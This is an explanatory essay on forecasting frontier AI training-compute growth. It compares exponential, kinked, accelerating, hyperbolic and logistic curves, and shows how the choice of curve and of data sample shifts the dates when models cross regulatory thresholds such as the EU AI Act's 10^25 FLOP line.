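# How the choice of trend curve for compute growth changes AI governance conclusions

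## Compute growth and the rules that depend on it

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the largest language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, it has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose public databases supply many of the figures that analysts debate. Lawmakers, trade officials and AI companies now make decisions whose effect depends on how long that growth lasts. For instance, a law that covers every model above a fixed amount of compute might cover a few dozen models in a few years, or several hundred. Choosing that amount, or predicting its effect, requires fitting a curve to past figures and extending it forward. Different curves can fit the same figures closely but diverge within a few years, so the choice of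 curve may settle a policy question before anyone has debated the policy.

### What compute and capacity measure

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Multiplying that speed by the number of chips and the time they run gives the maximum they could perform. Large training runs typically reach only 30–50% of this maximum because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

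Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, includes a small worked case: ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020 that took about 2,500 days of running time on Nvidia's V100 chip. The V100 performs 125 trillion FLOP a second at its peak. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed 30% utilisation, the sum is:

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

If the developer has published the model's design, Epoch AI prefers to count the training operations directly. For a transformer, the standard design of language models, the count is roughly 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data, where parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each example, and about four more for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters.

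The developers of the largest models often publish neither kind of detail, which makes the estimates rough. Epoch AI expects a figure it grades "confident" to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, probably the most cited training run, rests on secondhand reporting and is graded speculative.

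Computing capacity is a rate, measured in operations per second, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. Data centres hold a mixture of chips, so Epoch AI converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, which is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in a coarse 8-bit number format and half as many in the 16-bit format common in training. Installed capacity is the sum over all the chips in use. The world total passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Chip sales add to installed capacity, but the two need not grow at the same rate in any given year. Companies use this capacity to run experiments and answer customers' requests as well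 as to train models.

### Why more compute has gone with better models

Extra compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data. "Scaling laws" relate compute, model size and performance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount on tasks including language, image recognition and code, and this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024, attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade to scale, and calls compute the best available predictor of broad capability.

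The link between training compute and capability is looser than the word "law" suggests. Scaling laws are regularities in past measurements and could fail at sizes nobody has tried. They also predict technical scores, not usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 although its gains were in line with scaling laws. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and still beat it on a range of tests. Better algorithms account for cases like that, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that they bring a gain of between twofold and sixfold a year. Models also improve when they use more compute while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. Training compute still appeals to regulators, I think fairly, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, unlike any test score.

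### Reading a logarithmic plot

Since 2020 the compute trend for the five largest language models has risen by a factor of about 10,000. On an ordinary plot, nearly all of that history would look flat along the bottom axis. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic plot, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiples, so 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are evenly spaced. Each step is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM).

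On a plot whose vertical axis rises tenfold at each interval, growth by the same factor every year makes a straight line, and faster growth makes a steeper one. If the line bends downwards, percentage growth has fallen, but the amount added each year may still be rising. Small gaps on the plot can represent large differences, since a point less than a third of an interval above the line is at twice the line's value.

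A yearly growth factor *g* converts to a doubling time like this:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles every 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699 = 5.2 months, where 0.301 and 0.699 are the base-10 logarithms of 2 and 5. The 0.699 is also the slope of the trend line on a log scale, about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year for the growth rate, or a doubling every 6 to 4.6 months. The difference compounds, so after four years 4× growth has multiplied compute by 256 and 6× growth by 1,296.

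Errors in the data can be converted to time in the same way. If compute grows 5× a year, a threefold error in a model's training compute equals about eight months of growth, and a 31-fold error equals more than two years.

### Growth rates at the end of 2026

All the rates in the table except the one for the largest site come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3× a year.

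| Series | Growth a year | Doubling time | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.7 |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months | 0.5 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.4 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

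Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may well exist, since developers disclose little. The largest known data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI puts it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, ahead of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1.019 million. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, Colossus 2 could in principle repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days.

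Compute grows less smoothly than these rates suggest. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows the site growing from 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 556,000 in April 2026 and 1,112,000 in June, with each increase coming as a block of new chips came online. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales because developers have bought better chips, used more of them in each run, and kept the runs going for longer. If both growth rates held, the largest run would double every year relative to the chips sold in the same period. There is some room for that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

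### Thresholds, chip exports and dated plans

A compute threshold is a legal line at a fixed amount of training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer takes on extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run. If frontier training compute grows 5× a year, it rises from the European threshold to the Californian one in 17 months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes the European threshold for staying fixed while frontier training compute doubles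 about every six months. Regulators need to forecast the training compute of every sizeable model, including those well behind the leader. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extending current trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Export controls restrict which chips a country's companies may sell abroad, and the United States uses them to limit China's access to advanced AI hardware. Chip speed, price-performance and installed capacity matter more here than the size of any single training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The world's largest site was that size in September 2024, so on this one comparison the lag is a little over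 two years. How long Huawei would need to reach today's record depends on the growth rate one assumes for Chinese capacity. Anyone who sets a chip limit to preserve a lead has to assume a growth rate for both sides.

Safety plans depend on compute growth less directly. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing risks as their models become more capable. These frameworks tend to make "if-then" commitments, which require certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Safeguards take time to build, so someone has to estimate when a model will gain the dangerous capability. Forecasters often base these estimates on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, or on a direct measure of capability. One such measure is the time horizon tracked by the research organisation METR,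 which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success on software tasks, the time horizon had reached about 30 minutes and was doubling every seven months. Bengio and colleagues extrapolated this trend to tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

### Where a good fit to the past can mislead

That projection already looks too slow. By late 2026 the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though their success rate may be below 80%.

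Extending the 2023 trend in chip sales would instead have overestimated growth. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew at roughly 6× a year in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT, and has grown at about 2.5× a year since. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have given a 36-fold rise, but the actual rise was about sixfold. Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips ship in volume.

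A curve can fit past compute totals well and still miss a coming slowdown, because the totals don't show what produced the growth. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely because developers eventually want to use the model. Epoch AI suggests that overall growth could slow after 2027, when this source runs out, unless developers make up for it with more chips.

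Bengio and colleagues give two very different figures for how much training compute could grow by 2030. They write that if 5× annual growth continues, the largest models could train on roughly 3,000 times more compute than today, which is about five years of growth at that rate. They also cite forecasts in which supplies of energy, chips and data leave room for a 125-fold rise, which is three years of growth at the same rate.

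## Four curves from one starting point

Projections of a 125-fold and a 3,000-fold rise in training compute by 2030 differ because of an assumption about limits, which a formula makes explicit. The five usual formulas each have their own shape and their own explanation of why compute grows. When two curves fit the past equally well, that explanation may be the only reason to prefer one of them.

In all five, C(t) is the training compute of the largest run *t* years after a starting date, and C0 is its value on that date. The growth rate *r* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 5× a year means r = ln 5, or about 1.61. The constant *e* is about 2.718.

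### Straight lines and bent lines

The exponential has a single rate that never changes:

C(t) = C0 × e^(r × t)

With r = ln 5, this equals C0 × 5^t. Besides the starting level, the only parameter to estimate is the slope of its line on a logarithmic plot. An exponential describes anything that grows in proportion to its own size. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) justifies its median projection with this kind of growth. Investment in the largest run had grown about 3× a year and AI revenue was growing at a similar pace, so Epoch AI expected each to keep paying for the other until 2030.

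The product of several exponentials is also an exponential. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5× a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2×, close to the 5× a year that Epoch AI measures for training compute. The match is rough because the figures cover different periods, but it means that training compute can keep growing 5× a year only if budgets and chip performance per dollar both keep growing at their current rates.

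A piecewise exponential changes rate at a break date T:

up to T: C(t) = C0 × e^(r1 × t)

after T: C(t) = C0 × e^(r1 × T) × e^(r2 × (t − T))

On a logarithmic plot this is two straight lines that meet at a kink. In the discontinuous version the level also jumps at T, for example because a developer switches on a very large new data centre. A kink occurs when one source of growth runs out, or a new one opens, at a particular time. Chip sales had a kink after the rush of 2023, and training runs might get one too. Epoch AI points out that the top labs' compute has grown faster than chip production partly because they have taken a larger share of the world's compute. Once they hold most of it, their growth depends on total production.

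The sharp corner is a simplification, since real growth rates seldom change on a single day. The break also adds two parameters, a date and a second growth rate, which makes it easy to fit a kink to noisy data when the underlying trend has none.

### Curves that speed up

In a double exponential the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If the rate starts at r and rises continuously at a yearly rate *a*, then:

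C(t) = C0 × e^(r × (e^(a × t) − 1) ÷ a)

The curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic plot, and it approaches an ordinary exponential as *a* approaches zero. It implies some force that strengthens every year. For example, investors might raise their budgets by a bigger multiple each year as returns come in, or AI systems might speed up chip design and data centre construction. In Epoch AI's "aggressive" scenario from 2025, investors expect trillions in revenue from automation within a decade, and developers build a $1 trillion cluster by 2030. Even in this scenario, Epoch AI assumes that power supply then slows investment growth to 30% a year. Modelling a boom can therefore require an accelerating curve for the first years and a kink afterwards.

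A hyperbolic curve ties the growth rate to the level of compute instead of to the calendar. If the growth rate is proportional to C^b for some small positive number *b*, the solution is:

C(t) = C0 ÷ (1 − t ÷ T)^(1 ÷ b), where T = 1 ÷ (b × r)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before by a constant proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and the formula gives an infinite value at date T. The curve represents a feedback loop in which more compute makes better AI, and better AI raises the growth rate of compute. If a tenfold rise in compute speeds up growth by about a quarter (b = 0.1) and growth starts at 5× a year, T is 6.2 years after the start.

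Nothing physical reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic curve must fail before T. Analysts who use one usually care about the years before it fails, when the curve can be hard to tell apart from a double exponential. The hyperbolic curve just described, starting at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, would give 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP after one year, which is unremarkable, and 6 × 10^33 FLOP after five.

### A curve with a ceiling

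The logistic curve has a ceiling K:

C(t) = K ÷ (1 + A × e^(−r × t)), where A = K ÷ C0 − 1

Its growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − C ÷ K), the original rate multiplied by the unused share of the ceiling. When C is 1% of K, the curve grows at 99% of its original rate and looks exponential. When C reaches half of K, the growth rate has halved and the amount added each year peaks, then shrinks.

A logistic curve fits a world in which growth is limited by a finite resource, such as money, electricity or patience. In Epoch AI's "conservative" scenario, which is close to logistic, companies finish the clusters already under construction, AI progress disappoints, and investment in the largest cluster levels off at about $30 billion. Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling, K, because it barely affects the curve until growth gets near it. An analyst who wants a ceiling in a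 compute forecast therefore generally has to take it from another source, such as an estimate of power supply.

### The worked example

This section compares four of these formulas, all started from the same run, to show how much the choice matters. It omits the hyperbolic curve because the double exponential already represents acceleration and stays finite.

The starting point is 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI scaled up what it knew of Grok-3 to get 246 million H100-hours for the run, and it warns that the public statements from xAI behind the figure are often vague. The estimate implies that the chips ran at about 56% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed. Large runs usually reach a lower percentage, so the true total may well be lower.

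From there the four reference curves run as follows:

- Steady grows 5× a year throughout.
- Kinked grows 5× a year until July 2027 and 2.5× a year afterwards.
- Logistic starts at 5× a year and has a ceiling of 10^29 FLOP.
- Accelerating is a double exponential that starts at 5× a year, with the logarithmic growth rate rising by 10% a year (a = 0.1).

These parameters are illustrative round numbers, not fits to data. The 2.5× matches recent growth in chip sales, and the break date is around when developers may be unable to lengthen their training runs further. The ceiling and the 10% acceleration have less support.

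| Largest run (FLOP) | Logistic | Kinked | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| July 2026 | 2.45 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| July 2027 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.8 × 10^28 |
| July 2028 | 3.9 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| July 2029 | 7.6 × 10^28 | 7.8 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^29 | 1.4 × 10^30 |
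| July 2030 | 9.4 × 10^28 | 2.0 × 10^29 | 1.6 × 10^30 | 1.7 × 10^31 |

After one year the highest curve is 11% above the lowest, after two years it is about 60% above, and after five years it is more than 180 times as high. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 3 in its estimates for its best-documented models. An error that large in the starting estimate would exceed the gap between the highest and lowest curves until about March 2028.

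This happens because all four curves begin at the same level and with almost exactly the same slope, so they separate only as their slopes change, which takes time. The gap between the accelerating and steady curves, in natural logarithms, is roughly ½ × a × r × t², or 0.08 × t². The accelerating curve is therefore about 8% higher after one year and about 38% higher after two. By year five, the approximation gives a sevenfold gap and the exact formula gives an elevenfold one.

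| Date of passing | Logistic | Kinked | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | June 2027 | May 2027 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| 10^29 FLOP | never | October 2029 | October 2028 | May 2028 |
| 10^30 FLOP | never | April 2032 | March 2030 | May 2029 |

The choice of curve barely affects conclusions about the first two years but largely determines conclusions about 2030. An official preparing for the first 10^28 run gets the same date from every curve, to within three months. For the first 10^30 run, the answer ranges from May 2029 to never.

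A curve's parameters can matter as much as its formula. Moving the kink a year later, to July 2028, doubles every later value on that curve. Raising the logistic ceiling tenfold, to 10^30, changes the July 2027 value by 11% but multiplies the July 2030 value by 6.5. In 2027, no one could tell the two ceilings apart using compute estimates accurate to within a factor of 3.

The training cost each curve implies for 2030 is a partial check on its plausibility. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million. If chips keep gaining 49% a year in performance per dollar, the July 2030 run would cost around $13 billion on the logistic curve, $26 billion on the kinked one and $210 billion on the steady one. It would cost about $2.3 trillion on the accelerating curve, while the whole industry's capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year.

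Chip capacity gives a similar result. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. If that rate continues from the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026, the steady curve's July 2030 run would occupy every AI chip in the world for two weeks at 40% utilisation, and the accelerating curve's run would occupy them for five months. The steady curve therefore looks expensive but possible, while the accelerating curve would have to slow before 2030 unless chip production also speeds up.

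### Where the runs of 2026 fall

By December 2026, the four curves range from 4.7 × 10^27 to 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, at about a tenth of that. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual record, but most of the evidence that has come out this year suggests it is well below all four curves.

The clearest evidence comes from Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. He said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and in many cases far less. He included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. The Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心) reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A year earlier, Epoch AI had guessed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, and graded the guess speculative. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong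 forum discussion, McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns by trial and reward.

The word "most" allows exceptions. In that discussion Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of training runs, thinks the statement is consistent with larger totals for Anthropic's biggest models, and he assumes 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. He guesses that Anthropic's next, larger run, which the company has postponed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If that run set the record in mid-2027, it would be about an eighth of the steady curve's value.

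FLOP counts also depend on number format, since the same hardware running for the same time can perform several times as many operations in 8-bit format as in 16-bit. Nesov's earlier forecast for a 2027 frontier model was 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit format, so part of the fourfold drop to 1.5 × 10^27 comes from a change of format.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is probably larger. OpenAI calls it the company's biggest training project and used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. The company has not said how long the run lasted. Running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP if they were H100s, or 8 × 10^26 if they were Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as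 fast. The steady curve's value for September 2026 is 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which 100,000 Blackwell chips would need more than a year to reach. Astra could have used more compute than Grok 4, since OpenAI might have used many more than 100,000 chips and pretraining is only part of the total, but a tenfold increase seems unlikely.

Another candidate is Grok 5. In a May 2026 filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX told prospective investors that the model was in training at Colossus 2. Unreleased models at other companies could also be larger than anything public.

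A shortage of hardware doesn't explain the shortfall. At its current size, Colossus 2 could perform the steady curve's December 2026 run in a little over three months, although SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The next generation of sites will be larger. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. That is nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP a month, taking GPT-4 as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The steady curve's run at that date would take the whole site about six months.

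Developers seem to have found better uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that a 10^27 run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months when the company was preparing GPT-5. Josh You thought that "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips to serve users and run experiments. The experiments take a lot of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the named model's final run as the last step of a long process that also includes trial runs, synthetic data and models that never reach the public. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-5's step down in size would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Astra fits that prediction, since even the lower figure above is about five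 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5.

Total spending has meanwhile kept growing roughly along a steady curve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so this spending buys roughly 4.5 to 6 times as much compute each year. The companies' total compute could be on the steady curve while their largest single runs fall behind it.

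All four reference curves assume that the record grew about fivefold a year from July 2025, and on present evidence it probably did not. Because the curves share this assumption, their agreement over the first two years doesn't show that it is correct. The dates, at least, are simple to correct, because on a curve that grows 5× a year, being ten times too high is the same as being 17 months too early. If the record was still 5 × 10^26 in December 2026, fivefold growth resumed from there, and the kink came 17 months later, the first 10^28 run would arrive between August and November 2028 instead of between March and June 2027.

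## Choosing which compute figures to fit

All four reference curves begin with fivefold annual growth, a rate that depends on which models are in the sample. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted an exponential, the simplest curve, to several selections of models from its database, using models released up to May of that year. The growth rates ranged from 3.7× to 9.5× a year.

| Models in the sample | Period | Growth a year | 90% confidence interval | Time for a hundredfold rise |
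|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models, older definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7× | 3.4× to 4.0× | 3.5 years |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× | 3.3 years |
| Running top ten by compute | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× | 2.8 years |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× | 2.0 years |

Each interval covers the uncertainty within one selection but not the uncertainty from choosing between selections. The interval for the top ten doesn't overlap the two above it.

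These differences matter sooner than differences between curves do. After two years the reference curves differ by only about 60%, whereas exponentials that grow 3.7× and 5.3× a year from the same point already differ by a factor of two. After five years those two exponentials differ by a factor of six, not far short of the eightfold gap between the steady and kinked curves. An exponential that grows 9.5× a year would by then be more than a hundred times higher than the 3.7× one.

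### What counts as the frontier

The notable models include small ones that became famous for a new method as well as the giant runs that interest regulators. To isolate the giant runs, Epoch AI used to select models whose log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window. That average depends on how many small models are in the database. Epoch AI now prefers the running top ten, the models that were among the ten largest when released, because outliers and low-compute models affect it less. Growth was similar for every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, at between 5.15× and 5.44× a year.

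*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) instead counts models within one order of magnitude of the largest run so far. A regulator might want this definition because its threshold rises with the largest run. But it is unreliable for fitting a growth rate, since one exceptionally large run can push every other model out of the set.

The 9.5× rate for language models reflects a one-time catch-up, since they started small and reached the scale of the largest models of any kind around mid-2020, about when OpenAI released GPT-3. From then until May 2024, compute for the ten largest language models grew about 5.0× a year (interval 3.1× to 7.3×). Narrowing the sample further makes the estimate less reliable. Compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone grew 10.9× a year, but that estimate uses only five models and has an interval of 4.0× to 62.6×.

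An analyst working in June 2020 would have faced the same choice with less data. Training compute had grown 3.2× a year for notable models since 2010 and 6.9× a year for frontier models. Extending these rates from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have predicted a record of between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4 came out that month at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.5 times the lower prediction and less than a third of the higher one.

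### Two Go players and the 2018 slowdown

Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two models DeepMind published in 2017 that played the board game Go, out of its preferred estimate of recent frontier growth. They used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, according to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), and no other model used a similar amount until Google's Meena in 2020.

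Including the two AlphaGo models hardly changes a single exponential fitted to the whole period, with compute for the top ten models growing about 5.3× a year either way. The two models matter when the fit allows the growth rate to change. Epoch AI found that frontier growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2× a year if the sample excludes them and to 3.3× if it includes them. Their very high compute in 2017 makes growth look faster before the slowdown and slower after it. Over five years, compute would grow 1,300-fold at 4.2× a year and 390-fold at 3.3×.

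Epoch AI excluded the AlphaGo models as untypical of modern machine learning. They were trained by reinforcement learning, and most of their compute was used to simulate games that generated training data. That was a good reason in 2024, but it is weaker now. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that, according to xAI, Grok 4 used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as Grok 3. Language models also generate much of their own training data during reinforcement learning. It is still reasonable to exclude AlphaGo on the grounds that its compute was so far above that of neighbouring models for three years. But an analyst who excludes it because of how it used compute should explain why Grok 4 is included.

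### What a training total includes

The total for Grok 4 also depends on which operations are counted. Epoch AI includes pretraining and the training of any earlier model that became a component. It records fine-tuning in a separate column if the developer calls it fine-tuning or if a distinct phase clearly started from a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning can fit that description, so two careful analysts could record different totals for the same model. The choice made little difference when reinforcement learning used little compute, but it could now change the trend.

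The totals also leave out experiments and abandoned runs, and including them can reverse a trend. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's whole development probably took more, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Number formats add a smaller distortion because Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. A developer that switches to 8-bit training could therefore double its recorded compute, equivalent to about five months of growth, without using more chips or time.

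### Estimates in place of disclosure

These choices would be easier to check if developers published their compute totals, but leading developers have released fewer training details in recent years. When Epoch AI doesn't know enough about a model's chips or design to calculate its training compute, it can estimate the figure from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and combines these estimates with whatever it knows about the developer's hardware.

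A newer model may reach the same score with less compute because its algorithms are better, so this method can overestimate its compute. If that error grew every year, the fitted trend would be too steep. To limit the error, Epoch AI compared the leading models of 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute affects scores, because it derived them from scores. The same advice applies to anyone who uses compute to predict dangerous capabilities.

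The weak point of counting chip-hours is the assumed utilisation. In its work on research spending, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pretraining and only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time running the model rather than updating it. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies about 56% utilisation over 246 million H100-hours. If half of those hours instead went to pretraining at 25% and half to reinforcement learning at 12.5%, a split invented for illustration, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of the published estimate.

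An error of that size in the latest record changes the estimated growth rate. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the record grew 4.3× a year. If Grok 4's true total were a third of the estimate, the rate would be 3.4×, and if it were three times the estimate, 5.3×. A line fitted to dozens of models would change less, but errors average out only if they are independent, and many recent estimates depend on the same assumptions about utilisation.

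Charts of compute growth also contain fewer recent data points than their dates suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, so the headline rate of 5× a year since 2020 mainly describes growth before then. If Grok 4 still held the record for training compute in December 2026, the average growth rate since GPT-3 would be 3.1× a year.

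Some models are left out of the fit because too little is known about them. Rahman and colleagues searched benchmark leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English for models above 10^23 FLOP. They confirmed 81 and listed another 86 that might qualify but lacked enough detail, including Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora. Of the confirmed models, 38 were free to download, and most of those were below 10^24 FLOP. As the largest developers disclose less, smaller, open models make up more of the confirmed sample, which will probably understate compute growth among the largest models.

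### Late arrivals and the 48-fold year

The delay in recording small models has the opposite effect. Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has over 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, advances the state of the art, or has comparable historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is greater. A very large model meets the cost threshold at release, but a small one may take years to gather enough citations. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days but says others can take months.

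The last year or two of data on notable models contains too few small ones, which raises average compute and can make its growth appear to accelerate. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that at least 324 models had passed 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them counted as notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate.

The citation threshold has also risen, from 1,000 in the 2024 study to 5,000 now, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't mention the change. Anyone who repeats the 2024 fit on a fresh download may be fitting a different set of older models.

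Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, calculated growth from the yearly medians of Epoch AI's notable models, using data from February 2026. Median training compute rose 47.8× from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35× from 2024 to 2025. Their own summary of the data suggests why:

| Year | Models | Smallest (FLOP) | Median | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65 | 4.9 × 10^16 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
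| 2024 | 48 | 5.9 × 10^20 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 37 | 9.6 × 10^21 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The sample shrank by almost half in two years, and its smallest model at the end used nearly 200,000 times as much compute as its smallest at the start. Small models were dropping out of the sample, which raises the median even if no developer trains anything bigger. The largest run in the 2024 sample was smaller than the largest in 2023. Averaged over both years, compute grew 8.0× a year by the median, 4.4× by the mean and 3.2× by the maximum, all calculated from the same models.

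Clancy and Naugle attribute the 48-fold jump to the rapid evolution of language models and use the 1.35× as a growth factor for frontier models, though they call their figures preliminary and notional. From the 2025 median, growth of 1.35× a year would not reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP until 2028, but GPT-4 had passed it by 2023. Clancy and Naugle chose the notable models because the frontier list adds few models a year and many of its entries lack details. A small sample at a fixed rank, such as the ten largest models, would still have served them better, because a small model added late can't change which models are in it.

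### Matching the series to the policy question

Even a clean series of training compute answers only some policy questions. The others depend on hardware, which analysts measure in several ways.

| Series | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest runs | When will a model first cross a legal threshold? | Developers rarely disclose totals |
| Training compute of all models | How many models will a threshold cover? | Small models are missing or late |
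| Stock of chips | How much AI work can the world do at once? | Some chips sold are not yet running |
| New chips per quarter | How quickly would a limit on sales have an effect? | Sales jump with each chip generation |
| Performance per dollar | Who can afford a run of a given size? | Gains come in bursts |

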